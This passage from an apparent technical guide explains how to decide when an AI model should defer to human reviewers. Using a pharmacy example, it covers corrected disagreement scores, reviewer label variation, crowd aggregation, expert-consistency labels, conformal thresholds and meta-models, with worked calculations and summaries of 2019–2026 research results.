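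The panel also needs a sample of agreements, to catch shared errors. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) compares two AI judges, one of them GPT-6 Astra, on 990 benchmark items. Without looking at the benchmark's labels, the researchers re-examined every item on which at least one judge contradicted the label, along with a control sample on which both judges agreed with it.

### Correcting for disagreement between reviewers

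Panels are expensive, but *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the gain from deferring without reference labels. The method subtracts the rate at which reviewers disagree with each other from the rate at which they disagree with the model. In the paper, the reviewer is a stronger language model that can take over from a weaker one, but the algebra also works for a pool of pharmacists.

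For a given question, let *q*(*y*) be the chance that answer *y* is correct, and let *s*(*y*) be the share of pharmacists who would give that answer. Let *m* be the model's answer.

1. The model's chance of being right is *a* = *q*(*m*).
2. A pharmacist picked at random gives answer *y* with probability *s*(*y*), and that answer is correct with probability *q*(*y*). Her chance of being right is the sum over all answers, *b* = Σ *q*(*y*)*s*(*y*). Multiplying the two probabilities assumes that her answer is independent of the correct one once the question is known.
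3. The gain from deferring is therefore Σ *q*(*y*)*s*(*y*) − *q*(*m*).
4. Since *q* is unknown, Noorani and colleagues replace it with *s*, which gives Σ *s*(*y*)² − *s*(*m*).
5. The first term is the chance that two pharmacists agree with each other, and the second is the chance that one of them agrees with the model. Writing each as 1 minus a disagreement rate gives the score that they call *corrected disagreement*:

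*b* − *a* ≈ Pr(a reviewer disagrees with the model) − Pr(a reviewer disagrees with another reviewer)

The score estimates the model's accuracy by how often it agrees with a pharmacist, and a pharmacist's accuracy by how often she agrees with a colleague. Using the raw disagreement rate instead would set *b* at 1, which assumes that pharmacists always agree with each other. In the earlier example, the model and the pharmacist disagreed on 40% of questions about herbal remedies. If two pharmacists disagree with each other on 38% of such questions, the estimated gain from deferring is only 0.02, less than the 0.05 cost of a review.

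Suppose the model answers "yes" to a question and 90% of pharmacists would answer "no". A pharmacist disagrees with the model with probability 0.90, and two pharmacists disagree with each other with probability 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18. The score is 0.90 − 0.18 = 0.72, so the policy should defer. If the pharmacists are split 50/50, both probabilities are 0.50 and the score is 0, so asking one of them would be no better than accepting the model's answer.

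In a yes-or-no task, the correction mainly changes the threshold for deferring. At a review cost of 0.05, the policy should defer if more than about 55% of pharmacists would contradict the model, whereas a policy using the raw rate would defer at anything above 5%. When many answers are possible, the correction can also change which questions should be reviewed first. For example, pharmacists might spread evenly over five answers to one question, including the model's, while 70% of them contradict the model on a second, yes-or-no question. The first question has the higher raw rate (0.80 versus 0.70) but the lower corrected score (0 versus 0.28).

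### Tests with a stronger model as the reviewer

To apply the score, Noorani and colleagues collected several answers to each training question from both models. They recorded how often the strong model's answers differed from the weak model's and from each other. They then trained two small predictors on the weak model's internal activations, one for each disagreement rate. For each new question, the system subtracts one prediction from the other and passes the question on if the result is above a threshold. It does not need to query the strong model before deciding, and training does not require knowing the correct answers.

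They compared this with other ways of choosing which questions to pass on. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the strong model takes 20% of the questions and the weak model gives one answer to each. "Trained on correctness" is a predictor trained on correct answers to tell whether the weak model was right. "Best possible" uses the true gain on every question.

| Method | Mathematics (MATH-500) | Database queries (Spider) | Programming (AceCode) |
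|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model alone | 38.0 | 49.9 | 44.7 |
| Trained on correctness | 46.0 | 60.1 | 50.1 |
| Raw disagreement | 46.4 | 60.5 | 51.8 |
| Corrected disagreement | 51.3 | 60.8 | 51.9 |
| Best possible | 57.8 | 69.8 | 64.6 |

The correction added almost 5 points in mathematics but hardly anything in the other two tasks. Both disagreement scores did better than the predictor trained on correctness, even though that predictor had access to more information. But knowing that the weak model is likely to be wrong does not show whether the strong model would do better, and sending the strong model a question that neither can answer wastes part of the budget.

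The advantage was smaller when the weak model could try each question several times. When it gave eight answers to each mathematics question and half of the questions went to the strong model, the system reached 68.6% by using corrected disagreement to choose which questions to pass on. It reached 69.4% by passing on the questions where the weak model's own answers were most divided.

Noorani and colleagues also tested agents, where the system decides at each step whether the strong model should act. In WebShop, a simulated online store, the strong model was a policy trained specifically for the task. When it took about 20% of the steps, the agent completed 21.0% of 200 tasks with corrected disagreement and 6.5% with raw disagreement. It completed 16.0% when the steps were chosen at random, so raw disagreement was worse than random choice. With so few tasks, the 5-point lead of corrected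 disagreement over random choice could be due to chance. When the strong model took about 60% of the steps, the agent completed more tasks with corrected disagreement than with raw disagreement (76.5% against 71.5%) but had a lower average task score (0.828 against 0.880).

In a second test, on multi-step function calling, the difference between the two scores was not statistically significant. The strong model in that test, GPT-5-mini, struggled with the tasks itself. The experiments suggest that the correction is worth making when few cases can go to the reviewer, but that its benefit varies widely between tasks.

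None of the experiments involved human reviewers. Disagreement among them would be harder to measure because a pharmacist who is asked the same question again would remember her first answer, whereas a language model can answer it ten times. The pharmacy therefore needs a second pharmacist to answer the same questions. Since each question gets only one or two answers, the pharmacy has to estimate disagreement between pharmacists for groups of questions rather than for each question.

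### When most reviewers are wrong

The fourth step of the derivation, replacing *q* with *s*, assumes that the share of pharmacists who give each answer equals the chance that the answer is correct. Suppose again that the model says "yes" and 90% of pharmacists would say "no", but that "no" is correct only 10% of the time. The pharmacist's chance of being right is 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18, and the model's is 0.90. The true gain from deferring is −0.72, while the score is still 0.72. More reviews of the same kind would not reveal the problem, because the pharmacists' answers look the same whether "no" is correct 90% or 10% of the time.

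A panel can test the assumption by ruling on a random sample of questions where 90% of pharmacists contradict the model. If the majority is right on a share *r* of them, the true gain is 1.8*r* − 0.9. When the majority is right on 45 out of 50, the gain is 0.72, which matches the score. At 30 out of 50 it is only 0.18, and at 25 it is zero. The pharmacy still needs some reference labels from elsewhere, but far fewer than it would need to settle every case.

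The score can still work when the pharmacists are less accurate than the model, as long as they don't tend to make the same errors. Suppose the model is right and each pharmacist has an independent 10% chance of a slip. The score is 0.10 − 0.18 = −0.08, close to the true gain of −0.10, and the policy correctly keeps the question. But if all the pharmacists learned the same outdated rule, they would agree with each other and contradict the model's correct answer. The score would then be 1, while the true gain would be −1.

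### When reviewers know more than the model

The second step of the derivation assumes that the pharmacist has no side information. This was reasonable in the experiments, since both models saw the same input. It doesn't hold for a pharmacist who can open a patient's record, because her answer depends on facts that also help determine the correct answer.

Suppose many patients ask whether they can take the usual dose of an antibiotic. The correct answer depends on their kidney function, and is "yes" for half of them and "no" for the other half. The model is given only the question and always answers "yes", so it is right half the time. The pharmacists check the kidney test and are always right, so the true gain from deferring is 0.50.

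Now suppose the pharmacy measures disagreement between pharmacists by comparing their answers to the same question from different patients. Those answers differ half the time because the patients differ. The score is then 0.50 − 0.50 = 0, so the policy never defers, even though the pharmacists never make a mistake. If two pharmacists instead answer for the same patient using the same record, they always agree, and the score is 0.50 − 0 = 0.50, which is the true gain.

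The derivation can accommodate side information if it starts from the question and the record together. The pharmacy can calculate both disagreement rates for pharmacists who see the same record, then average over the patients whose questions look alike to the model. So when it sends 200 questions to a second pharmacist, she should see what the first one saw. If she gets only the question, some of their disagreements will reflect the missing record, and the pharmacy will underestimate the value of asking a pharmacist who has it. Disagreements between pharmacists who have the same record need a separate explanation, but they belong in the correction.

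### Disagreements that are not worth resolving

Even an accurate forecast of disagreement may direct reviewers to the wrong places. *When Should Humans Step In?* (Tan, Sagan and colleagues, 2026) studied which parts of a case to send to a human, using 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference. A language model scored each paper on ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A selection rule then chose a few aspects for humans to score, and a statistical model combined the human and AI scores to predict the paper's average reviewer score.

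Under a linear model, Tan and colleagues show that the value of asking a human about a single aspect is the product of two quantities. One is the *residual uncertainty*, the variance in the human's judgment that the AI's scores do not explain. The other is the *predictive relevance*, which measures how strongly that unexplained part is related to the final score. Suppose the AI always rates clarity 0.2 higher than a human would. The two disagree on every paper, but asking the human adds nothing because the statistical model can subtract 0.2. Asking also adds nothing if the human's view of clarity is unpredictable but unrelated to the final score.

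Tan and colleagues compared eight selection rules. One learned to predict the gap between the AI's and the human's scores, then selected the aspects with the largest predicted gaps for human judgment. The table shows the average prediction error on a ten-point scale for five of the rules, using ridge regression and two human judgments per paper. The last two rows show the error with no human judgments and with only human judgments, covering all ten aspects.

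| Selection rule | GPT-5-mini | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance times uncertainty | 0.486 | 0.476 | 0.517 |
| Fixed list of aspects | 0.484 | 0.476 | 0.516 |
| Largest predicted disagreement | 0.564 | 0.607 | 0.615 |
| Random aspects | 0.580 | 0.591 | 0.672 |
| Relevance alone | 0.616 | 0.619 | 0.708 |
| *No human judgments* | 0.711 | 0.758 | 0.823 |
| *Human judgments on all ten aspects* | 0.481 | 0.466 | 0.497 |

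Seeking disagreement was only a little better than choosing at random for two of the language models, and slightly worse for GPT-4.1. The rule that combined relevance and uncertainty needed only two questions to come close to the accuracy of a full human review. The three rules not shown in the table estimate the same value in other ways, and their errors were at most 0.03 higher.

However, a fixed list of questions did just as well, starting with the rigour of a paper's claims and evidence, then its originality. The learned rule nearly always picked the same two aspects, so in this dataset the benefit came from knowing which aspects matter in general, not from adapting to each paper. The results are probably optimistic too. A language model extracted the "human judgments" from existing reviews, so no reviewer answered new questions, and the scores in those same reviews formed the target.

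The objection is weaker against corrected disagreement, which estimates a gain in correct answers and not just the size of a gap. But that score weights all errors equally, so the pharmacy would have to weight each disagreement by the harm a wrong answer could do.

Rare dangers need separate treatment. The rules never selected ethics and societal impact within the budgets that Tan and colleagues studied, because only 1.6% to 3.8% of reviews discussed it and the human signal hardly varied. The researchers recommend deciding in advance that a human will always judge such aspects. In their tests, this added one question per paper and changed the prediction error by less than 0.01. A pharmacy could similarly keep a short list of dangerous drug combinations and send every question about them to a pharmacist, whatever the estimated gain.

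## When reviewers disagree with each other

Two pharmacists may answer the same question differently even when they have the same record. The rate of such *reviewer–reviewer disagreements* helps estimate the gain from deferring, but what the pharmacy should do about the questions themselves depends on why the pharmacists differ.

Two reviewers may disagree because one of them was careless. Suppose each pharmacist makes a careless mistake on 10% of yes-or-no questions, independently of her colleagues. Two pharmacists will then disagree on 18% of questions, and a third will break the tie correctly 90% of the time. Another label is a cheap and effective remedy for this kind of disagreement.

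Reviewers may also disagree because the question leaves out a fact that the answer depends on. For example, a patient may ask whether she can take an antibiotic without mentioning her kidney function. One pharmacist may assume her kidneys are healthy and say yes, while another says no to be safe. A third pharmacist would also be guessing, so the question should go to someone who can look up her kidney test, or back to the patient.

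Finally, competent professionals may disagree even when they have all the facts. Suppose 60% of pharmacists would tell a patient on warfarin to give up cranberry juice, and 40% would allow a glass a day. Asking 100 of them would measure the split more precisely but wouldn't remove it, and deferring to whoever is on duty would give the patient one of the two views by chance. It would be better to tell her that pharmacists differ, which way most of them lean, and why. Researchers call differences between labellers that are not simply mistakes *human label variation*. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that a system for collecting labels on such questions has to choose the labeller as well as the case, because the label depends on who gives it.

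When two pharmacists disagree, the pharmacy can look for the cause by asking one of them the same question again some weeks later, mixed in with new ones. If she changes her answer, carelessness is a likely explanation. If the two agree once they see the kidney test result, the question lacked information. If they still disagree after seeing the same facts and discussing their reasons, they probably have a real difference of opinion.

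Carelessness may account for much of the disagreement between reviewers. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*, cite a finding that radiologists diagnosing tuberculosis disagree with their colleagues 25% of the time and with themselves 20% of the time. Most of their disagreement with colleagues could therefore arise without any difference of opinion.

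Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, looked for causes of disagreement in a much larger set of judgments. HealthBench is a dataset for evaluating language models' replies to health questions. In the part they used, 186 physicians judged whether replies met particular criteria, usually with two physicians per case, and they split on 22.5% of 29,511 cases. A separate group process had sorted some of the questions by type. Physicians split on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty and on nearly the same share, 13.4%, where medicine itself had no clear answer. They split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded.

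So it may be worth asking for a missing fact before paying for a third opinion. But the type of question explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. The result for questions where the medicine is unclear may also apply only to grading, since two physicians who would treat a patient differently can still agree that a reply should admit the uncertainty. When Borgohain and Mariathas dropped the votes of seven outlying physicians, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They could not estimate how much of the disagreement came from carelessness, because no physician judged the same case twice.

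### Predicting which cases will split reviewers

A pharmacy could save expert time if it knew beforehand which questions its pharmacists would disagree on. Raghu and colleagues first proposed training a model directly on doctors' disagreement, using photographs of the retina. Doctors had graded each photograph from 1 to 5 for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. Most photographs had one to three grades. On more than 20% of them, the doctors disagreed about whether to refer the patient to a specialist.

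The obvious way to predict disagreement has two steps. A classifier first learns what share of doctors would give each grade, and a formula then turns those shares into a disagreement score. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the shares, the chance that two grades drawn at random differ is:

disagreement = 1 − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + *p*₄² + *p*₅²)

Raghu and colleagues instead calculated the score from the doctors' actual grades and trained a model to predict from the photograph whether the score would be high or low. They measured success by the chance that a model ranks a high-disagreement photograph above a low-disagreement one, where guessing would achieve 50%. The direct model reached 78.1%, compared with 73.4% for the basic two-step model and 76.6% for a strengthened version.

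Disagreement matters to a patient mainly because her own doctor may be wrong, so a second test used photographs that had grades from many specialists and a consensus grade that three doctors had reached by discussion. The best direct model scored 81.0% at predicting where the majority grade differed from the consensus, and the best two-step model scored 79.0%. The direct models ranked the photographs by difficulty about as well as a ranking based on five doctors' grades, and the two-step models did about as well as one based on four.

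Raghu and colleagues attribute the direct model's advantage to information that the doctors had but the photograph didn't show, such as the patient's medical history. Suppose two patients have photographs that look alike, but 90% of doctors would refer the first patient and only 10% would refer the second. For either patient, two doctors disagree with probability 1 − (0.90² + 0.10²) = 0.18. The two-step model averages the shares before it calculates the disagreement, so it predicts that 50% of doctors would refer either patient, which gives a disagreement of 0.50. The direct model learns from the disagreement for each patient, so it predicts the correct 0.18.

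The excess of 0.32 is the variance in the share of doctors giving each answer, among patients who look alike, added up over the possible answers. In the example, the share of doctors who would refer is either 0.90 or 0.10, which has a variance of 0.16, and the share who would not refer has the same variance. The two-step score is too high whenever the doctors' extra information affects their answers, but the ranking of cases gets worse only if the excess varies between photographs. This can't be the whole explanation, because the direct method also did better in an experiment with blurred pictures and simulated labels, where nothing was hidden from the model (88.0% against 75.8% on one of two datasets).

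It is much less clear whether the approach works for free text. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict which HealthBench cases physicians would disagree on. Simple features such as length reached 58%, and a numerical representation of the full text did no better than guessing. They used a general-purpose representation, and nearly all cases had only two physicians' votes, so a stronger model or more votes might improve the predictions. Still, the pharmacy should not assume it can predict disagreement from the wording of its questions.

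### Abstaining when the model and the crowd differ

A disagreement score also doesn't show which way reviewers lean. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) points out that the score is the same whether 20% or 80% of people would choose a label. A policy that uses the estimated shares can compare them with the model's probabilities.

*CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) builds an abstention rule on that comparison. It pairs a classifier trained on majority labels with a second model that estimates how a crowd of people would label each item. The system abstains if the classifier's probabilities are too far from the crowd's estimated shares. Suppose the classifier gives "yes" a 95% chance, but only an estimated 60% of people would say "yes". The distance, which is half the sum of the differences for "yes" and "no", is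 0.35, so the system abstains if its threshold is below that. A classifier that is as evenly split as the crowd would pass this test despite having no clear answer, so most of the better versions also treat the classifier's own uncertainty as a reason to abstain.

The rule worked well on ChaosNLI, a dataset in which 100 people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A classifier that had to be 90% accurate on the items it answered could answer only 8.5% of the test set with an ordinary confidence threshold, but 35.6% with a version of the crowd comparison. However, the test set had only 312 items.

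On hate speech, the crowd comparison was no better than a confidence threshold when the test data resembled the training data. Both had about 70% coverage at 90% accuracy. The crowd comparison did better on three hate speech datasets that the classifier had not seen, but Khurana and colleagues report those results for whichever group of annotators worked best on each dataset, so a user who had to choose a group in advance might gain less.

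The method also needs a lot of data, either about 100 labels for each item in a small training set or individual annotators who have each labelled more than 2,000 items. A pharmacy could not realistically ask 100 pharmacists about every cranberry juice question. If it did and found that they disagreed, abstaining would give the patient no information, when the pharmacy could have told her about the disagreement.

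Later work uses language models to predict the split. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) prompts a model for the majority label, a list of individual annotators' labels, or the share of annotators who chose each label. If a model could do this reliably, we would not need to ask 100 pharmacists each new question. But its prediction might be wrong, and reporting a split that doesn't exist is also an error.

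### Disagreement and ignorance

When a model predicts that pharmacists would split 50/50, the cause may be real disagreement among them or too little information about their views. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty *aleatoric* and the second *epistemic*. More labels reduce epistemic uncertainty but can't remove aleatoric uncertainty.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, proposes a way to separate the two. Lail works at Composo AI, and the paper is about language models that act as judges, grading outputs in place of human experts. Its starting point is an established identity:

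total uncertainty = expected disagreement among the experts + ignorance about the experts

The paper measures all three as entropy, which for a yes-or-no question runs from 0 bits (certainty) to 1 bit (an even chance). Suppose the pharmacy knows that its pharmacists are evenly divided on one question. On a second question, it knows that they all agree, but thinks they are equally likely to say yes or no. The total is 1 bit for both questions, but for the first it is all disagreement, so another label would give the pharmacy no new information. The uncertainty about the second question is all ignorance, which a single label would remove.

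Real cases lie in between, so Lail counts the judge's prediction as a certain number of labels and adds the real ones. A regression on labels already collected estimates that number. Suppose it is five, and the judge predicts that 80% of pharmacists would say yes. The prediction then counts as four yeses and one no. If four real pharmacists have said yes and six have said no, the total is eight yeses and seven noes.

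One of Lail's formulas gives the expected reduction in squared error from one more label. It divides the predicted chance that two pharmacists disagree by (*n* + 1)², where *n* is the total number of real and assumed labels. For a question with a tally of eight to seven, the value is 0.498 ÷ 16² = 0.0019. A question nobody has answered has only the assumed labels, which are split four to one, so its value is 0.32 ÷ 6² = 0.0089. One more label is therefore expected to reduce squared error more than four times as much on the unanswered question, even though the answered one is closer to an even split and has higher total uncertainty.

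Lail tested the separation on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, using descriptions that revealed varying amounts about how each die was weighted. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted how often each side would come up. The estimate of ignorance correlated at 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the die's true unpredictability. The judge's stated confidence was no guide to its accuracy, averaging 90.9 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 14.8 when the description was so informative that the predictions were almost perfect.

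The second experiment used 3,113 ChaosNLI items. The judge by itself misplaced about 23% of the annotators on average, compared with about 8% expected from sampling alone, so it could not be trusted to report how annotators split. Lail gave the system between 0 and 10 human labels per item, then compared rules for choosing the 10% of items that should get more labels. The table shows how much each rule reduced the total distance between the estimated and actual shares.

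| Rule for choosing items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Most ignorance | 15.0 |
| Fewest labels so far | 14.3 |
| Random | 8.3 |
| Most total uncertainty | 8.2 |

Choosing the most uncertain items, as many people would by instinct, was no better than choosing at random. Ranking by ignorance removed 83% more error, but choosing the items with the fewest labels so far, a similar method that needs no model, did about as well. The 0.7-unit difference between them is well within the margin of error (−6.3 to +7.1). Lail's planned main comparison, the ranking based on the formula above, removed 12.7 units, and its lead over total uncertainty was inconclusive.

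According to Lail, the simple rule did about as well as the full method because the regression treated almost every prediction as worth about five labels, so the ranking by ignorance mostly followed the label counts. The full method has therefore succeeded only on dice. Lail also notes that each experiment used one judge model and one prompt design, and that no public dataset has both many labels per item and some items that are clearly more familiar to the judge than others. Until someone tests the method on such a dataset, a pharmacy that wants to know what its pharmacists think might as well collect its next labels on the questions that have the fewest.

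These labels reduce uncertainty about what the pharmacists think, but not necessarily about warfarin itself. If most pharmacists are wrong, the model's estimate will converge on their mistake.

### When reviewers' agreement can stand in for the truth

It is tempting to use reviewers' agreement as the reference label, particularly when there are no outcomes to check it against. The simplest version is a majority vote, which treats all reviewers as equally good. In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each reviewer's error rates from the answers alone. It works roughly like this:

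1. Take the majority answer to each case as provisionally correct.
2. Compare each reviewer's answers with the provisional ones, and estimate how often she gives each answer when a particular answer is correct.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer to each case, giving more weight to reviewers with lower error rates.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates stop changing.

The result can go against the majority. Suppose one pharmacist is right 95% of the time and says no, while two who are right 70% of the time say yes. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds for "no" are 0.95/0.05 = 19, and the odds for "yes" are (0.70/0.30)² = 5.4. The probability that "no" is correct is then 19/(19 + 5.4), or 78%.

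Multiplying the odds is valid only if the reviewers' errors are independent given the correct answer. The table shows what happens when that assumption fails for three reviewers who are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. In the middle row, all three reviewers are wrong on 10% of the questions, and on the rest each errs independently one time in nine.

| Errors | Unanimous answers | Share of unanimous answers that are wrong |
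|---|---|---|
| Independent | 52% | 1.5% |
| Partly shared | 73% | 14% |
| Fully shared | 100% | 20% |

As the errors become more alike, the reviewers agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. With fully shared errors, the Dawid–Skene method would estimate each reviewer's accuracy at 100%. If "yes" and "no" are correct equally often and the errors are evenly spread between them, three independent reviewers with an accuracy of about 90% would produce exactly the same pattern of answers as the reviewers in the middle row, so no analysis of the answers could tell the two groups apart. Yet only about 0.1% of the independent reviewers' unanimous answers would be wrong, compared with 14% in the middle row.

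Reviewers can make the same errors without sharing a prejudice, because some cases are harder than others. Raghu and colleagues show two photographs with the same consensus grade. Every doctor gave that grade to one photograph, but their grades for the other varied widely. The chance of an error therefore depends on the photograph as well as on the doctor and the correct grade, which violates the independence assumption. Reviewers may also make the same errors as the model, and comparing the model with a panel's unanimous answers would not reveal those errors either.

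### Treating consistent decisions as labels

Sometimes experts' agreement is the only evidence available. If doctors never order a test for a certain kind of patient, nobody knows what the test would have shown. The usual correction for selective labels gives extra weight to outcomes that are rarely observed, so it can't help when no outcomes are observed. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that these outcomes are often missing because experts find the cases easy. They propose using the experts' decisions in place of the missing outcomes.

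They train one model to predict what an expert would decide. If the model gives a probability of more than 95% that the expert would make the decision that leaves the outcome unobserved, they treat that decision as the correct label. Otherwise they use the observed outcomes. They tested this on data from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports to investigate. The data included the first report about each of 47,305 children. The outcome was whether the child was placed outside the home within two years, which was known only for the reports that workers had chosen to investigate. The added labels made no difference to overall performance, because workers were almost certain to dismiss only a few of the reports. The labels helped considerably when the researchers altered the data to include many more such reports.

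In most organizations only one expert decides each case, so consistency is hard to observe. A model may predict a decision with confidence because all experts would make it, or because one expert handles all cases of that kind. To distinguish these possibilities, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, estimate how the prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more. They treat a case as consistent if hardly any such change would move the prediction, or if many experts' decisions push it in the same direction. The consistent decisions can then serve as labels. In another version, the system defers the consistent cases to the experts and trains the model only on the rest.

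De-Arteaga and colleagues tested the labels on emergency-room records with 20 simulated experts. The observed outcome was hospitalization, but the simulation assumed that patients who were over 65 or in severe pain also needed priority. A model trained on hospitalization alone ranked a patient who needed priority above one who didn't 79.6% of the time. Adding the consistent decisions raised this to about 86%, even when the experts were usually wrong about some other patients. But the simulation made the experts very accurate about the older patients and those in pain, which ensured that most of the consistent decisions were correct.

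The method assumes that consistent decisions are correct, and De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the data can't confirm this. Experts may be consistent because they share a false belief or a bias. When all 20 simulated experts failed to prioritize 80% of the women who needed priority, the labels did no harm, because the decisions weren't uniform enough to meet the 95% requirement for consistency. When all 20 turned away every woman, the decisions met the requirement, and the score fell from 79.5% to 60.2%.

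They suggest checking, as a warning sign, whether the new labels change how often the model selects people from different groups. In the simulation where every expert turned away every woman, the gap between men's and women's selection rates shifted by 59 percentage points, compared with 10 to 21 points in the less extreme simulations. A large shift doesn't prove that the new labels are biased, since the old labels may have been the biased ones. The check also works only for groups that somebody thinks to compare. If every pharmacist learned the same wrong rule about a herbal remedy, the check would miss the error because men and women would get the same wrong answer.

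## Training a separate model to decide when to defer

Once the pharmacy has paired answers, and reference labels for at least some of them, it can build a deferral policy. It can train the language model itself to defer, or leave the model unchanged and have a separate, usually much smaller, program decide which questions to defer. This program can be as simple as a single threshold or as complex as a neural network that learns to answer and to defer at the same time. The simpler versions need fewer labels and often perform nearly as well.

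### Thresholds on confidence

The simplest policy defers whenever the model's confidence falls below a fixed threshold. If pharmacists are right on 95% of every kind of question and each review carries a penalty of 0.05, the best threshold is 0.90, because below that the pharmacist's advantage exceeds the penalty. The rule is easy to understand, and the pharmacy needs only one accuracy figure for its pharmacists. However, the pharmacy must check the model's confidence against reference labels. If the model is right on only 80% of the questions where it reports a confidence of 0.90, the pharmacy should treat that 0.90 as 0.80.

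A threshold works poorly when reviewers' accuracy varies. It would send the herbal tea question to the pharmacist, who is hardly more likely than the model to get it right. It also can't choose between reviewers. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) compares a learned policy with a baseline that defers when confidence is below 0.5 and then picks an available expert at random. In a test with three partly simulated experts, each knowledgeable about four of ten kinds of image, the experts the learned policy consulted were right much more often than those the baseline consulted.

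Conformal prediction is a more systematic way to set a threshold. The pharmacy takes questions with known answers and notes the probability the model gave each correct answer. Suppose this probability was above 0.15 for 95% of the questions. For a new question, the pharmacy lists every answer the model gives a probability above 0.15. If new questions resemble the old ones, the list will include the correct answer about 95% of the time. For the ibuprofen question, the model might give 0.80 to "don't take it" and 0.17 to "take it under certain conditions", so the list would include both answers.

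In *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) let the model answer if the list contains exactly one label. Otherwise, the model defers to the expert who has been best at telling apart the labels on the list. Someone who is mediocre overall but good at distinguishing cats from dogs therefore gets the pictures for which the list contains those two labels. The policy needs no training, and experts can join or leave at any time as long as their past answers are on file.

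On 9,000 small photographs with labels from real people, one image classifier was right 92.4% of the time by itself and 99.6% with this method, which deferred 63% of the photographs. If the most accurate person available for each photograph, picked in hindsight, had labelled it, the accuracy would have been 98.95%. At the pharmacy's fee, errors and reviews together would cost 0.036 per photograph, compared with 0.076 for the classifier alone. These results are probably a little optimistic, because Bary and colleagues tried many settings for the lists and reported the most accurate. On a second set of images, the best classifier was right 99.1% of the time by itself. The method raised this to 99.4% by deferring about 4 images in 200, a gain of about half an image in 200.

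The method still needs labels. Bary and colleagues used 1,000 labelled images to set the threshold, and about 20 past answers per category from each person. With around 15 per category, accuracy in one test fell below the hindsight benchmark. The method also decides whether to defer based only on the model's uncertainty, so the herbal tea question would still go to the pharmacist. If only one pharmacist is on duty, there is no choice of expert to make, and the method is little more than a confidence threshold.

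### Comparing two estimated accuracies

To handle the tea question properly, the pharmacy has to estimate how accurate the language model and a pharmacist would each be. It can train one small model to predict from the question whether the language model will be right, and another to predict whether a pharmacist will be. It then compares the expected losses from answering, deferring and abstaining as before. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) uses the same comparison between answering and deferring for numerical predictions.

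Each of the two models can be simple, such as a table of past accuracy by topic. But the policy acts on the difference between two uncertain estimates. With 50 labelled questions on a topic, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points, which is more than the 5-point fee. The pharmacy would do better to start with a few broad topics.

Mozannar and Sontag tested this method, which they credit to another 2019 paper by Raghu and co-workers, on classifying tweets as hateful, offensive or neither. With one simulated expert, it reached 92.4% accuracy, compared with 92.9% for the joint training they propose. They also measured the gap in false alarm rates between tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier alone, 0.03 for an expert who was equally accurate on both groups, and 0.449 when the comparison method chose between the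 two. A deferral policy can thus make a system less fair than either of its parts, so the pharmacy should check error rates for different groups of patients with the policy in place.

### Learning from the model's own output

The topic of a question gives little information about how the model handled that particular question, but the model's output gives more. A *meta-model* uses clues in this output to predict whether the first model is right. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (*LLM Performance Predictors*, 2026) built one for content moderation, where a language model decides whether a text or video falls into a category such as hate or violence.

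Bachar and colleagues required the language model to reply with a single digit that stood for "no", "yes", "not enough evidence" or "the definition doesn't settle this". They calculated features from the probabilities of the most likely tokens, including the highest probability, its lead over the second and the entropy. They also used the model's self-reported confidence and whether it had chosen one of the two inconclusive answers. They fitted a ridge regression to past cases marked 1 if the language model was right and 0 if it was wrong. Ridge regression is a linear formula that keeps its weights small so that overlapping features don't distort it. They then converted the formula's score into a probability and sent any case below a threshold to a human.

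They tested nine language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have since overtaken all nine. The data were 1,680 English texts and 1,500 short videos in 12 languages. The texts yielded about 3,500 training examples, because a text could have labels for several categories. The videos yielded about 800.

On texts, the meta-model ranked right answers above wrong ones better than any single feature did, for all seven language models with results. For GPT-4o-mini, it put 93.5% of pairs in the correct order, compared with 83.6% for the best single feature, but for GPT-4o the improvement was only from 90.5% to 90.6%. On videos, the meta-model did better than the best single feature for three language models and worse for six. Token probabilities were the most useful features in most cases, and leaving out self-reported confidence raised costs by roughly 5% to 15%. Asking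 the models to reason step by step made them more confident without making their confidence more accurate, so Bachar and colleagues left out the features based on that reasoning.

They report that the meta-model cut the expected cost for GPT-4o-mini on texts to $38, from $132 with the best single feature. This overstates the benefit, because their formula subtracts the cost of each error a reviewer catches even though the total already excludes it. The published accuracy scores and review counts are enough to work out what happened to the roughly 900 test cases, 150 of which the language model got wrong. A review cost about 64% as much as a missed error, so the last column adds 0.64 per review to the number of missed errors.

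| Policy | Errors caught | Errors missed | Needless reviews | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask a human | 0 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Best single feature | 117 | 33 | 214 | 245 |
| Meta-model | 105 | 45 | 43 | 140 |

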